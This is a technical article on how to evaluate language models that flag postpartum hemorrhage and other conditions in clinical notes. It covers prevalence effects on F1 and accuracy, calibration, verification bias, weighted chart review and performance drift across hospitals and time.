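Accuracy is misleading for rare conditions, and uterine rupture is an extreme example. Flan-T5 had an accuracy of 0.992 but a PPV of only 0.357, and a program that never reported a rupture would have had a higher accuracy of 0.996.

F1 does not depend on the number of true negatives. For direct mentions of hemorrhage, F1 was 0.897 on a test set with about 783 true negatives. With only 78 true negatives and the other counts unchanged, F1 would still be 0.897, but specificity would fall from 0.963 to 0.72.

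Leaving out the true negatives doesn't make F1 independent of prevalence. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) writes F1 as a function of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence:

F1 = 2 / (2 + [(1 − specificity) × (1 − p)/p + 1 − sensitivity] / sensitivity)

As the prevalence p falls, the ratio of negatives to positives, (1 − p)/p, grows and F1 drops. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) points out that the ranking of two methods can also change. This happens with Flan-T5 and the regular expression for a direct mention of hemorrhage. The regular expression had lower sensitivity (0.732) but higher specificity (0.986) than Flan-T5.

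| Prevalence | Flan-T5 F1 | Regular expression F1 | Flan-T5 accuracy | Accuracy of never flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30.8% (test set) | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.938 | 0.692 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.955 | 0.900 |
| 3% | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.961 | 0.970 |
| 1% | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.962 | 0.990 |

Assuming again that both methods keep their error rates, Flan-T5 has the better F1 only when more than about 9 percent of notes mention a hemorrhage. Below that, its extra false positives outweigh the extra cases it finds. As hemorrhages become rarer, its accuracy rises even though most of its flags become false positives.

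Prevalence also affects comparisons over time. When Alsentzer and colleagues tested Flan-T5 on 100 notes from 2015 to 2022, F1 for a direct mention was 0.963, up from 0.897 on the older notes. But 85 of those 100 notes mentioned a hemorrhage. At that prevalence, the sensitivity and specificity from the older notes would already give an F1 of 0.93, so more than half of the apparent improvement comes from the higher prevalence.

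Statisticians also object to F1 because it has no sound link to decisions. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) judged 32 measures on whether a model with the correct probabilities gets the best expected score, and whether the measure either describes purely statistical performance or properly weighs the harm of each kind of error. Only F1 failed both criteria. Alsentzer and colleagues chose it as their main measure because they cared most about the rare positive notes, which is reasonable for comparing prompts on the same 50 notes. Sensitivity, specificity and the prevalence of the test set are more useful to readers who want to apply the results elsewhere, because F1 and other measures of yes-or-no predictions can be calculated from them.

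### Scores, thresholds and areas under curves

A model that answers only yes or no has one operating point, which is its pair of sensitivity and specificity. A model that scores each note has many, because the user can choose the score above which to flag a note. Lowering this threshold finds more cases but also raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold, and AUROC is the area under this curve.

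Software will still compute an AUROC from yes/no answers by joining the single point to the corners of the plot. *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* (Muschelli, 2019) shows that the result depends on how the program treats ties. For Flan-T5's direct mentions, the area is 0.92 if a tie counts as half, as is usual, and 0.85 (sensitivity × specificity) if it counts as zero. In the paper's example, two commands in the statistics program Stata gave 0.604 and 0.364 for the same data. The straight lines also pass through operating points that the predictor can't produce.

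If a model outputs numeric scores, its AUROC doesn't change with prevalence as long as the kinds of cases and non-cases stay similar. AUROC is therefore useful for comparing models, but a model with a high AUROC can still have a poor PPV. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to measures for medical imaging, gives a simulated example of a rare condition where AUROC is 0.95 and average precision is 0.32.

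Average precision approximates the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which plots PPV against sensitivity. It is calculated by ranking the notes from highest to lowest score, computing PPV for the notes down to each true case, and averaging those values. A random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the prevalence, so an average precision of 0.32 would be no better than chance on the hemorrhage test set but about ten times better than chance in notes with a prevalence of 3 percent.

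*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that a condition's rarity is not a good reason to prefer AUPRC, though many researchers do so. When a model corrects the order of two wrongly ranked adjacent notes, AUROC rises by the same amount wherever they are in the ranking, while AUPRC rises more if they are near the top. AUPRC therefore suits a team that will read only the highest-scoring notes, but it also favors groups in which the condition is common. In simulations with one group at 5 percent prevalence and another at 1 percent, selecting models by AUPRC mainly helped the first group, and in the more realistic version it made the ranking worse for the second. Van Calster and colleagues add that AUPRC has no clear interpretation. Both metrics also average over many thresholds, whereas phenotyping eventually requires choosing one.

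Flan-T5 can produce scores. McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues (2023), in *CHiLL*, used the same 11-billion-parameter version and read the probabilities that the model gave to "yes" and "no" as its next token:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

McInerney and colleagues split notes into chunks of at most 512 tokens and kept the highest score from any chunk. With a threshold of 0.5, this is practically the any-chunk rule that Alsentzer and colleagues used. A higher threshold would require a more confident yes from at least one chunk. McInerney and colleagues also fed the scores into simple models that predicted outcomes such as readmission to hospital. Replacing the scores with yes/no answers lowered the AUROC of these predictions by 0.02 to 0.09, so the scores contained information that the yes/no answers lost.

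A stricter threshold could help a model that flags too many notes. *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction* (Martin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared open models with chart reviews of adults admitted to a hospital in Calgary. The smallest model had a mean sensitivity of 0.97 and a PPV of 0.4, or three false alarms for every two true cases it found. If its scores rank the notes well, a stricter threshold would remove many false alarms and lose few cases.

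The best threshold need not be 0.5. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) found optimal thresholds between 0.74 and 0.88 for language models predicting death in intensive care. In the opioid study, Lyu and colleagues maximized sensitivity plus specificity. Van Calster and colleagues criticize this method because it treats the two as equally important, which they almost never are in medicine. They would start by comparing the harm of a missed case with that of a false alarm.

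### Whether confidence scores can be trusted

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so nine in ten answers with a confidence of 0.9 should be correct. The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) computes it by sorting answers into ten equal ranges of confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each range, and averaging the gaps weighted by the number of answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with a confidence of 0.95, of which 54 are right (0.90), and 40 with a confidence of 0.75, of which 24 are right (0.60). The model is overconfident by 0.05 in the first range and 0.15 in the second, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09.

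Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident depends on the documents. Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, found that GPT-4.1 was mostly underconfident when extracting facts from drug labels, which follow a fixed format, but overconfident on free-text chest X-ray reports. They then used half of the labeled X-ray extractions to find the lowest confidence threshold at which no more than 10 percent of accepted extractions were wrong. At that threshold, GPT-4.1 had to reject 59 percent of its extractions and Llama-4-Maverick only 20 percent, although their F1 scores were almost the same (0.83 and 0.84). Llama's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones much better. On the other half of the extractions, 87 or 88 percent of the accepted ones were right, slightly below the 90 percent target.

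Asking a model how sure it is, instead of reading its token probabilities, may be of little use. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers to medical exam questions with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.70, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for token probabilities. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* (2026), a test on children's wrist X-rays, Gemini 1.5 Pro reported a confidence of 90 for 99.4 percent of the images.

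Results on extraction with newer models are better. *Unknown is not normal* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.014 for the stated confidence of Claude Haiku 4.5 when it judged whether findings were present or absent, and 0.048 for the token probabilities of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. A statistical correction fitted on 30 percent of the labeled data reduced both to 0.002. But a low ECE doesn't guarantee that a score is useful. A model that is right 99 percent of the time and always reports 0.99 has an ECE of zero, yet its scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

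Calibration also depends on prevalence, so a threshold chosen on an enriched sample won't work as well where the condition is rarer. Suppose a score of 0.9 for "this note mentions a hemorrhage" is correctly calibrated on the test set, where 30.8 percent of notes are true cases. The odds of a true case are 0.445 to 1 (0.308/0.692) before the model reads the note and 9 to 1 after, so the score multiplies the odds by about 20. At 3 percent prevalence, the starting odds are only 0.031 to 1, and multiplying by 20 gives about 0.63 to 1, a probability of 0.38. A hospital that flagged notes at this score would expect nine in ten to be true cases, but fewer than four in ten would be.

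### Small numbers of cases

Flan-T5's sensitivity of 1.000 for uterine rupture rests on five notes. A 95 percent confidence interval shows how far the true value might be from the measured one. Researchers calculate it with a method that captures the true value in at least 95 percent of repeated samples. If the true sensitivity is s, the model finds all five cases with probability s⁵. The lower end of the exact interval is the value of s at which this would happen only 2.5 percent of the time:

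s⁵ = 0.025, so s = 0.48

A model that misses half of all ruptures would still find all five in a sample of five about once in 32 tries. The confidence interval for sensitivity narrows slowly as the number of cases grows.

| Cases, all found | Lower end of the 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.69 |
| 29 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.96 |

The test set had 29 notes with a platelet transfusion and 29 with cryoprecipitate, and Flan-T5 found all of them. These results are much stronger evidence than its perfect recall for rupture. The PPV for rupture is also uncertain, because 5 correct flags out of 14 give an interval from 0.13 to 0.65.

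Uncertainty about specificity matters most when a researcher uses the formula to estimate PPV for a rare condition. For the direct mention of hemorrhage, 30 false positives among 813 notes give an interval for specificity of about 0.948 to 0.975. At 3 percent prevalence, even this narrow interval gives a PPV from 0.34 to 0.52. In the 2015 to 2022 sample, specificity was 1.000, but only 15 notes had no mention, so the true value could be as low as 0.78. PPV at 3 percent prevalence could then be anywhere from 0.12 to 1.

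These intervals assume that the notes are independent. Women in the full cohort had an average of 2.1 summaries, so some of the test notes may come from the same woman. Doctors copy sentences from one note to the next, and a phrase that causes a model error in one summary will often cause one in another. Two such notes provide little more information than one, so counting them as two makes the interval too narrow.

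A standard approximation of the effect of repeated notes is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of notes per woman and r is the correlation between the model's errors on notes from the same woman. If every woman had 2.1 notes and r were 0.8, the design effect would be 1.88. The 1,175 notes would then be equivalent to about 625 independent ones, and the correct intervals would be about 37 percent wider. The loss can be worse for rare concepts. If the five rupture notes described only three women, and the model always gave the same answer for notes from one woman, the lower end of the interval would fall from 0.48 to 0.29.

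The simplest remedy is to keep one note per woman. Another is a cluster bootstrap, which *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* (2026) used for several candidate diagnoses from the same case. For hemorrhage notes, the software would draw women at random with replacement, take all the notes for each woman drawn, and recompute the metric. After about a thousand repeats, the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. The bootstrap fails for uterine rupture because every draw that includes a rupture gives a sensitivity of 1, so the interval shrinks to a single point. For so few cases, the exact calculation with women as the unit is better.

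## Missed cases, and what a positive predictive value of 0.95 shows

Alsentzer and colleagues tested the hemorrhage diagnosis itself on 300 discharge summaries picked at random from the 2,598 that their blood-loss rule had flagged. Reviewers recorded the blood loss and the type of delivery from each summary, and 285 of the 300 met the definition. PPV was therefore 0.95, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.92 to 0.97.

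This is a good result, and enrichment did not inflate it, because the 300 notes came from flags raised across the whole cohort. If 95 percent of all the flags are right, the rule wrongly flagged about 130 of 271,081 notes, a specificity above 0.999. Such a high specificity makes sense because the rule flags a note only if it records a blood loss above 500 or 1,000 mL.

But the team did not review any unflagged notes for the diagnosis, so the rule's sensitivity is unknown, since any hemorrhages it missed are in those notes. If 95 percent of the 2,270 flagged deliveries were true cases, the rule found about 2,160 hemorrhages. Its sensitivity would then be 0.86 if the cohort had 2,500 hemorrhages in all and 0.22 if it had 10,000, with a PPV of 0.95 in both cases.

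Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026) note in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* that researchers often review every flagged patient but only some of the unflagged ones, or none.

### Signs that the rule missed many hemorrhages

The rule flagged 2,270 deliveries among 131,284 women, or 1.7 percent. Some women gave birth more than once between 1998 and 2015, so the rate per delivery was lower. Using nearly the same thresholds, Woo and colleagues found a hemorrhage in 7.3 percent of deliveries in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. At that rate, the Massachusetts cohort would have had about 9,600 hemorrhages, and the rule would have found fewer than a quarter of them.

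That comparison is probably too harsh, because Woo and colleagues counted losses exactly at the threshold and the Massachusetts rule did not. Their cohort also included only women with at least two prenatal visits and a mid-pregnancy ultrasound.

The largest difference may be in how staff judged blood loss. Woo and colleagues studied births from 2016 to 2021, when their hospitals were moving from estimating blood loss to measuring it. *Quantification of Blood Loss Improves Detection of Postpartum Hemorrhage* (Blosser, Smith and Poole, 2021) compared deliveries in the year before such a change with deliveries in the year after, about 2,700 in each. The share of women with a recorded loss of at least 1,000 mL rose from 2.1 to 6.5 percent, while the share who received a transfusion stayed at 2.0 percent.

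If measurement had tripled the rate throughout Woo's cohort, as it did in Blosser's, the rate without measurement would have been about 2.4 percent. At that rate, the Massachusetts rule would have found about 70 percent of the hemorrhages. Only some of the blood losses in Woo's cohort were measured, so the true figure lies somewhere in between. National figures also suggest that 1.7 percent is low. According to *Estimating the incidence and risk factors of postpartum hemorrhage*, billing records showed a hemorrhage in 2.7 percent of US deliveries in 2000 and 4.3 percent in 2019, and billing codes tend to undercount hemorrhages.

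Better evidence comes from the Massachusetts notes. All 1,175 test notes had a hemorrhage code, but only 212 gave a blood loss, which the rule needs to flag a note. The rule could not flag the other 82 percent, however well the model read them.

The figure of 212 appears to be the number of notes. Alsentzer and colleagues report a sensitivity of 0.535 for the regular expression that searched for blood loss, and no whole number out of 212 gives that result (113 would give 0.533 and 114 would give 0.538). They probably scored individual blood-loss values, of which a note can contain several, and counted the notes separately. If 212 were the number of values, even fewer notes would have contained one.

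Some coded notes may not describe a hemorrhage at all, so the 362 notes that state one outright are a fairer test. Even if every note that recorded a blood loss volume was among them, at least 150 of the 362 gave no volume. The rule could therefore catch at most 59 percent of the stated hemorrhages, and only if every recorded loss was above the threshold and the model read them all. The model missed about a quarter of the recorded values, which lowers the maximum to about 44 percent.

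These percentages are per note, and each woman had 2.1 summaries on average. If one summary left out the blood loss, another from the same stay may have included it, so the rule may have found a larger share of deliveries than of notes. Documentation also improved. In the sample of 100 coded notes from 2015 to 2022, 87 included the blood loss, so the same rule could miss far fewer hemorrhages in recent records.

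### "95 percent accurate" and "47 percent more patients"

Brigham and Women's Hospital's press release *Large Language Model Shows Promise in Helping Clinicians Identify Postpartum Hemorrhage* (2023) publicized two figures from the study. It describes the model as "95 percent accurate in identifying patients with the condition" and reports that it identified 47 percent more patients than billing codes did.

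The 95 percent is the PPV, not accuracy in the technical sense. Many readers would take "accurate in identifying patients" to mean that the model finds 95 percent of women with a hemorrhage, but that is a claim about sensitivity, which nobody tested. If 5 percent of the 131,284 women had a hemorrhage, and each woman is counted as one delivery, the rule would have found about 2,160 of some 6,560 cases and wrongly flagged about 110 women. Its accuracy would be 97 percent even though it missed two thirds of the hemorrhages.

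The press release also quotes Emily Alsentzer, the paper's first author, whose explanation conflates the 95 percent with a check of which flagged patients had a billing code. In the paper, the 95 percent comes from reviewers reading 300 notes, not from billing codes.

The 47 percent figure comes from the 285 confirmed notes, of which 136 (47.7 percent) had no hemorrhage code. That count uses the broader of two published lists of codes. With the other list, 148 notes (52 percent) had none. The paper's results section correctly describes the figure as the share of confirmed notes that the codes would have missed. Its abstract and the press release instead report "47% more patients", which is a different quantity.

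Of the 285 confirmed notes, the codes found 149 and the model found another 136, an increase of 91 percent over the codes alone. This overstates the model's gain because the 149 excludes all the coded notes that the model did not flag.

The published numbers allow a rough estimate of how many coded notes the whole cohort had:

1. If 95 percent of the 2,598 flagged notes are right, about 2,470 are true cases. About 1,290 of these have a code and 1,180 do not.
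2. Each of the 1,290 gives a blood loss. In the test set, only 18 percent of coded notes did.
3. If the test notes are typical, the 1,290 make up at most 18 percent of the cohort's coded notes, so there were at least 7,150 of those.

| Possible meaning of "47 percent" | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of confirmed notes that have no code | 136 / 285 | 48% |
| Increase over the codes, among confirmed notes only | 136 / 149 | 91% |
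| Increase over the codes, in the whole cohort | 1,180 / at least 7,150 | at most about 16% |

On this estimate, the codes marked nearly three times as many notes as the model. Many of the coded notes may not meet the blood-loss definition, so the two counts are not quite comparable. But the model and the codes seem to have found largely different women, so a researcher who wants to find most of the hemorrhages would use both.

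### Verification bias

Reviewing some unflagged notes and calculating sensitivity from all the reviewed notes together gives the wrong answer, often by a wide margin, because reviewers have read a large share of the flagged notes and a tiny share of the others. This error is called verification bias.

*An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) gives an invented example of 1,100 patients, of whom an algorithm flags 100. Reviewers check 50 of the flagged patients and 50 of the others.

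| | Reviewed: case | Reviewed: not a case | Whole group: case | Whole group: not a case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 49 | 1 | 98 | 2 |
| Unflagged | 3 | 47 | 60 | 940 |

Among the reviewed patients, sensitivity appears to be 49 of 52, or 0.94. But the reviewers read half of the flagged charts and only a twentieth of the unflagged ones, so the three missed cases represent 60 in the whole group. The 49 flagged cases represent 98, so the corrected sensitivity is 98 of 158, or 0.62. PPV is 0.98 in both calculations because it uses only flagged patients.

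Bhasin and colleagues give an interval of 0.55 to 0.68 for the corrected sensitivity, which is much too narrow. The estimate depends on three missed cases in 50 charts, so the true rate of missed cases could be from about 1 to 17 percent. That puts sensitivity between about 0.37 and 0.89.

The bias can also make specificity look lower than it is. Tang and colleagues simulated 162 situations in which reviewers read every flagged chart and a sample of the rest. On average, the uncorrected calculation overstated sensitivity by 0.13 and understated specificity by 0.38. Bhasin and colleagues found that both errors grow as the condition becomes rarer, so the uncorrected method is poorly suited to a rare complication like hemorrhage.

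### Estimating sensitivity from a weighted sample

The correction is to sample the flagged and unflagged notes separately and weight each reviewed note by the number of notes it represents. Suppose a hospital has 100,000 delivery notes and a model flags 2,000 of them for hemorrhage. Reviewers read 300 flagged notes and confirm 285. They also read 500 unflagged notes, chosen at random, and find five hemorrhages.

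| | Flagged notes | Unflagged notes |
|---|---|---|
| Notes in the hospital | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Notes reviewed | 300 | 500 |
| Weight of each reviewed note | 6.67 | 196 |
| Hemorrhages found by reviewers | 285 | 5 |
| Estimated hemorrhages in all notes | 1,900 | 980 |

Sensitivity = 1,900 / (1,900 + 980) = 0.66

Without the weights, it would appear to be 285 of 290, or 0.98.

Only 1 percent of the unflagged notes describe a hemorrhage, but there are so many unflagged notes that they contain a third of all the cases. The 1 percent estimate is imprecise because it is based on only five cases in 500 notes. The true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.3 percent, which would mean that the model missed between 320 and 2,270 hemorrhages and that its sensitivity is between 0.86 and 0.46. Uncertainty about PPV matters much less, since moving it from 0.92 to 0.97 changes the estimated sensitivity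 by about 0.01.

Halving the uncertainty requires reading four times as many notes. If the reviewers read 2,000 unflagged notes and found 20 hemorrhages, the range would narrow to between 0.56 and 0.76.

Finding no missed cases in a small sample is weak evidence that the model misses few. If 50 unflagged notes contained no hemorrhages, the true rate among unflagged notes could still be as high as 7 percent, and the model's sensitivity as low as 0.21. With none in 500 notes, sensitivity would be at least 0.73. The usual formula for the uncertainty gives zero when reviewers find no missed cases, so Tang and colleagues instead use an exact limit, like the 7 percent above.

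Tang and colleagues also tested the method on real records. RECUR is a program that detects the return of breast cancer from codes for diagnoses, treatments and scans. At Duke University's hospitals, reviewers had read the charts of all 3,336 patients in the study, so the right answer was known. Of the 2,503 patients whom the team could assess at three years, 108 had a recurrence, and RECUR's true sensitivity was 0.63. The team then estimated the sensitivity as if they had reviewed only the flagged patients and 125 random unflagged ones, and repeated this 500 times with different random samples. The estimates averaged 0.66, slightly too high, and the middle 95 percent of them ran from 0.45 to 0.87. A validation of this size can therefore distinguish a poor sensitivity from an excellent one, but not most smaller differences.

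The method depends on random selection. When Tang and colleagues made true cases slightly more likely to be reviewed than non-cases, the estimates of sensitivity became too low and the intervals missed the true value more often. Selection could be skewed this way if, for example, reviewers replace short summaries with longer ones.

Alsentzer and colleagues could have estimated how many hemorrhage cases they missed by reading a random sample of 500 unflagged notes. Their cohort had about 268,500 such notes, so each case found in the sample would have represented 537 notes. One case would have implied a sensitivity of about 0.82, and five would have implied 0.48. The team marked 24 concepts in 1,175 summaries, which is much more work than checking 500 for blood loss and delivery type.

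### Using keywords to reduce the reading

In a random sample of unflagged notes, reviewers spend nearly all their time on uneventful births. They can find more missed cases by dividing the unflagged notes into groups, or strata, by how likely the notes are to contain a missed case, and sampling the likelier group more heavily. Weighting each group separately keeps the estimate correct.

Suppose that 8,000 of the 98,000 unflagged notes contain a word such as "hemorrhage", "atony" or "transfused", and the other 90,000 contain none. Reviewers read 250 notes from each group. They find 28 hemorrhages in the first group and none in the second.

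Missed cases = 8,000 × 28/250 + 90,000 × 0/250 = 896

Sensitivity = 1,900 / (1,900 + 896) = 0.68

If the second group contains no hemorrhages, the range for sensitivity is 0.60 to 0.75. Reviewers would need a simple random sample of about 3,500 notes to get a range that narrow, so using the keywords has saved most of the reading. But even though reviewers found no hemorrhages in 250 notes from the second group, its true rate could be as high as 1.5 percent. That would add about 1,300 missed cases and lower sensitivity to 0.46, the same lower limit as before.

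The saving therefore depends on good reason to believe that notes without a keyword contain almost no cases. The list above doesn't justify that belief for hemorrhage, because a note that reads "vaginal delivery, EBL 700 cc" contains none of its words. Adding "EBL", "blood loss" and the names of the drugs would help. The remaining notes would then be very unlikely to count as hemorrhages if the reference standard is the discharge summary, but some could if it is the whole chart.

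Wang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *A chart review process aided by natural language processing*, used such groups to test billing codes for intentional self-harm in 62,129 adults with obesity. They searched the patients' notes for 2,681 medical concepts related to self-harm or suicide. They assumed that the 47,308 patients with neither a code nor a matching note were true negatives, and reviewed none of their charts. Another 14,260 had a matching note but no code. Reviewers read the charts of 265 of these patients and of 265 patients who had a code.

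One missed case was found among the 265 patients without a code, a suicide attempt that had led to a psychiatric admission. It represented about 54 patients, and by itself lowered the estimated sensitivity from about 0.94 to 0.82 (interval 0.49 to 0.92).

Even this broad search missed 23 of the 26 patients in the cohort who had died by suicide according to state death records. Those 23 had neither a relevant code nor a matching note. Wang and colleagues counted them as missed cases, but death records can't be used to find patients who harmed themselves and survived without any mention in their notes. If there were one such patient per thousand among the 47,308, the codes would have missed 47 more, and their sensitivity would fall from 0.82 to about 0.73.

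The study also shows the danger of stopping chart review early. Wang and colleagues reviewed charts in batches of ten and planned to stop once the interval for PPV lay entirely above or entirely below 0.75. That happened after 120 charts, when PPV was 0.60, and reviewing all 530 barely changed it (0.63). But at 120 charts, the interval for sensitivity ran from 0.21 to 0.94. A stopping rule based on PPV does not test whether the reviewers have read enough unflagged charts to estimate sensitivity.

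Highlighting the matched terms reduced the median review time from 11.4 to 6.0 minutes per chart. As with the hemorrhage annotations, though, reviewers may overlook what isn't highlighted.

Strata help much less when they don't separate the missed cases from the rest. In the Duke study, Tang and colleagues divided the unflagged patients into five groups by their RECUR risk scores. Even if they had known exactly where the missed cases were, sampling the groups in the best proportions would have reduced the variance of the estimate by only 7 to 19 percent. RECUR had given these patients low scores because their structured records showed few signs of recurrence, so the scores were poor predictors of which cases it had missed. Strata work better when they are based on information that the algorithm did not use.

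To choose the Swiss deliveries for their chart review, Walther and colleagues divided vaginal and cesarean births separately into 16 levels of risk, based on blood loss recorded in the delivery room, the fall in hemoglobin, procedures such as manual removal of the placenta, and signs of severe bleeding. They selected every birth from any level that had fewer than ten.

Weighting can make a reviewed sample represent only the group from which it was drawn. In *Using binary silver labels in electronic health records-based computable phenotyping algorithms*, Wang, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) weighted 145 reviewed charts to represent 1,028 possible cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. They had selected all 1,028 by diagnosis code, so the sensitivity is the share of true cases among coded encounters that the algorithm found, and it leaves out patients whose reaction nobody coded.

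Checking the Massachusetts notes for missed cases needs no new keyword search, because Flan-T5 had already answered 23 yes/no questions about every summary, including whether it mentioned a hemorrhage, a balloon in the uterus or a transfusion. Reviewers could start with unflagged notes that have a yes to any of these three questions or a hemorrhage code. Since the rule missed these notes mostly for lack of a blood-loss figure, the other answers provide the kind of independent information that RECUR's risk scores lacked.

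## Results in other diseases, hospitals, periods and models

Alsentzer and colleagues chose their hemorrhage prompts using notes from one hospital, Brigham and Women's. Doctors elsewhere, or at the same hospital ten years later, may write differently, so the prompts may work less well on their notes. The team tested Flan-T5 on later notes and on notes from a second hospital. Other groups have since tested newer models on other diseases.

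### Later notes

For the later period, the team annotated 100 discharge summaries from 2015 to 2022, all with a hemorrhage code.

| Concept | Sensitivity, 1998–2015 | Sensitivity, 2015–2022 | Notes found, 2015–2022 | PPV, 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misoprostol against bleeding | 0.938 | 0.529 | 9 of 17 | 1.000 |
| Fresh frozen plasma | 0.962 | 0.429 | 6 of 14 | 1.000 |
| Carboprost | 0.898 | 0.667 | 10 of 15 | 1.000 |
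| Uterine atony | 0.850 | 0.640 | 16 of 25 | 1.000 |
| Laceration | 0.976 | 0.870 | 47 of 54 | 0.922 |
| Direct mention of hemorrhage | 0.881 | 0.929 | 79 of 85 | 1.000 |
| Manual extraction of placenta | 0.782 | 1.000 | 13 of 13 | 0.684 |

Flan-T5 missed a much larger share of drugs and blood products in the later notes, but it raised almost no new false alarms. Across the three drugs that make the uterus contract, it found about 248 of 265 uses in the older notes (94 percent) and 43 of 64 in the later ones (67 percent). The samples are small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, because the 95 percent intervals for misoprostol (0.28 to 0.77) and plasma (0.18 to 0.71) in the later notes are both well below the earlier scores.

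The published tables don't explain the drop, but the share of coded notes recording a blood loss rose from 18 to 87 percent. This suggests that the hospitals had changed how they wrote summaries, perhaps by adopting templates. A drug that used to appear in a sentence may now appear in a list or under a new abbreviation.

The fall in note-level accuracy for blood loss, from 0.951 to 0.780, overstates the model's decline. Most of the older notes gave no figure, so the model was right on them whenever it returned nothing. Only 13 of the 100 later notes gave no figure. If all the errors were on notes that gave a figure, the model got about 58 of 212 such notes wrong in the older set (27 percent) and 22 of 87 in the later one (25 percent). Sensitivity for individual values also barely changed (0.745 and 0.757), but PPV fell from 0.905 to 0.813. Nearly one in five values extracted from the later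 notes was wrong, and the hemorrhage rule adds those values together.

### A second hospital

The prompts were developed using only Brigham notes, so notes from Massachusetts General Hospital served as an outside test. The team published F1 scores for 17 concepts that appeared in at least five notes at each hospital. Flan-T5 scored higher at Massachusetts General on 11 concepts and lower on six. For direct mentions of hemorrhage, F1 was 0.891 at the Brigham and 0.903 at Massachusetts General.

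Five of the six lower scores are based on 15 notes or fewer. The largest drop was for placenta accreta spectrum, from 0.846 to 0.421. These scores and the model's overall specificity imply that it found about 33 of 37 cases at the Brigham, with eight false alarms, and four of eight at Massachusetts General, with seven false alarms.

This is a fairly easy test because both hospitals are large academic centers in the same city and hospital group, and their notes came from one database and were labeled by one team. It shows that the prompts were not tied to the habits of the Brigham's doctors, but results could still differ at a community hospital with another record system.

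### Other diseases

Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers (2026), in *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, tested a December 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 100 long progress notes drawn at random from one Chicago hospital. They asked it which of 17 features, such as weakness, tremor or falls, each note documented, and gave it written definitions but no examples. A pre-medical student and a senior neurologist labeled the same notes separately, and the neurologist settled their 165 disagreements.

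Of the 1,700 decisions, 284 (17 percent) were positive in the final reference. GPT-5.2 found 262 of them and wrongly flagged 83 others, for a sensitivity of 0.92, a specificity of 0.94 and a PPV of 0.76. It differed from the reference on 105 decisions, compared with 93 for the student and 72 for the neurologist, whose rulings had shaped the reference. On average across the 17 features, the model was more sensitive than the student and the neurologist (0.92, against 0.80 and 0.78) but had a lower PPV (0.73, against 0.78 and 0.92).

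Hier and colleagues then reread the 83 false alarms and judged that in 45 of them the model was probably right and the annotators had overlooked the evidence. Counting those 45 as correct would raise PPV to 0.89. They did not reread the 22 misses.

*Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline* used a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in July 2026 to decide whether a patient had severe diarrhea from the drug trofinetide in each six-month period. Clinicians at the Texas clinic had labeled 183 such periods for 56 patients, 47 of them positive. The pipeline found 30 of the 47 positive periods (sensitivity 0.64). It flagged 42 periods in total, 12 of them incorrectly (PPV 0.71).

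The pipeline's errors varied over time. At six months, clinicians found severe diarrhea in 63.6 percent of patients and the pipeline found it in 45.5 percent. At 24 months, the pipeline found it in 30.8 percent and clinicians in 15.4 percent, but only 13 patients remained, so the difference is four patients against two. The six-month result is more worrying because 35 of the 47 positive periods fall there. Overall, the pipeline was right 84.2 percent of the time, compared with 82.5 percent for a rule that ignored the notes and marked every patient positive at six months and negative at every other visit.

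The team also tried something close to extract-then-phenotype. One prompt asked whether diarrhea had begun and another asked whether it was under control, and ordinary code combined the answers. The best of ten ways of combining them reached 79.4 percent, no better than the single question that the two prompts replaced (79.6 percent). The question about onset produced too many false alarms for any rule to correct. This approach works only if the model can extract the facts reliably, and whether diarrhea has begun at any point up to now is harder to determine from one note than a volume of blood.

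Schmidt, Ibing and colleagues (2026), in *Automating clinical phenotyping using natural language processing*, used a GPT-4 version from November 2023 to identify complications of Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut, in notes from Mount Sinai in New York. These complications include a narrowed bowel or an abscess. The prompt was few-shot, with three worked examples. On 150 single notes, GPT-4 had a sensitivity of 0.95 and a PPV of 0.86 for bowel complications. On 134 whole patients, checked against a full chart review, its sensitivity was 0.64 and its PPV was 0.68. A set of hand-written rules also did worse on whole patients, with sensitivity falling from 1.00 to 0.71 and PPV from 0.84 to 0.48.

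Part of that fall comes from combining many notes. The 584 patients had about 85 notes each, and if one wrong flag is enough to label a patient, false alarms accumulate, as they do across the chunks of a long note. But combining notes this way cannot explain the lower sensitivity. The evidence for some complications was probably in documents that the team had filtered out or never had.

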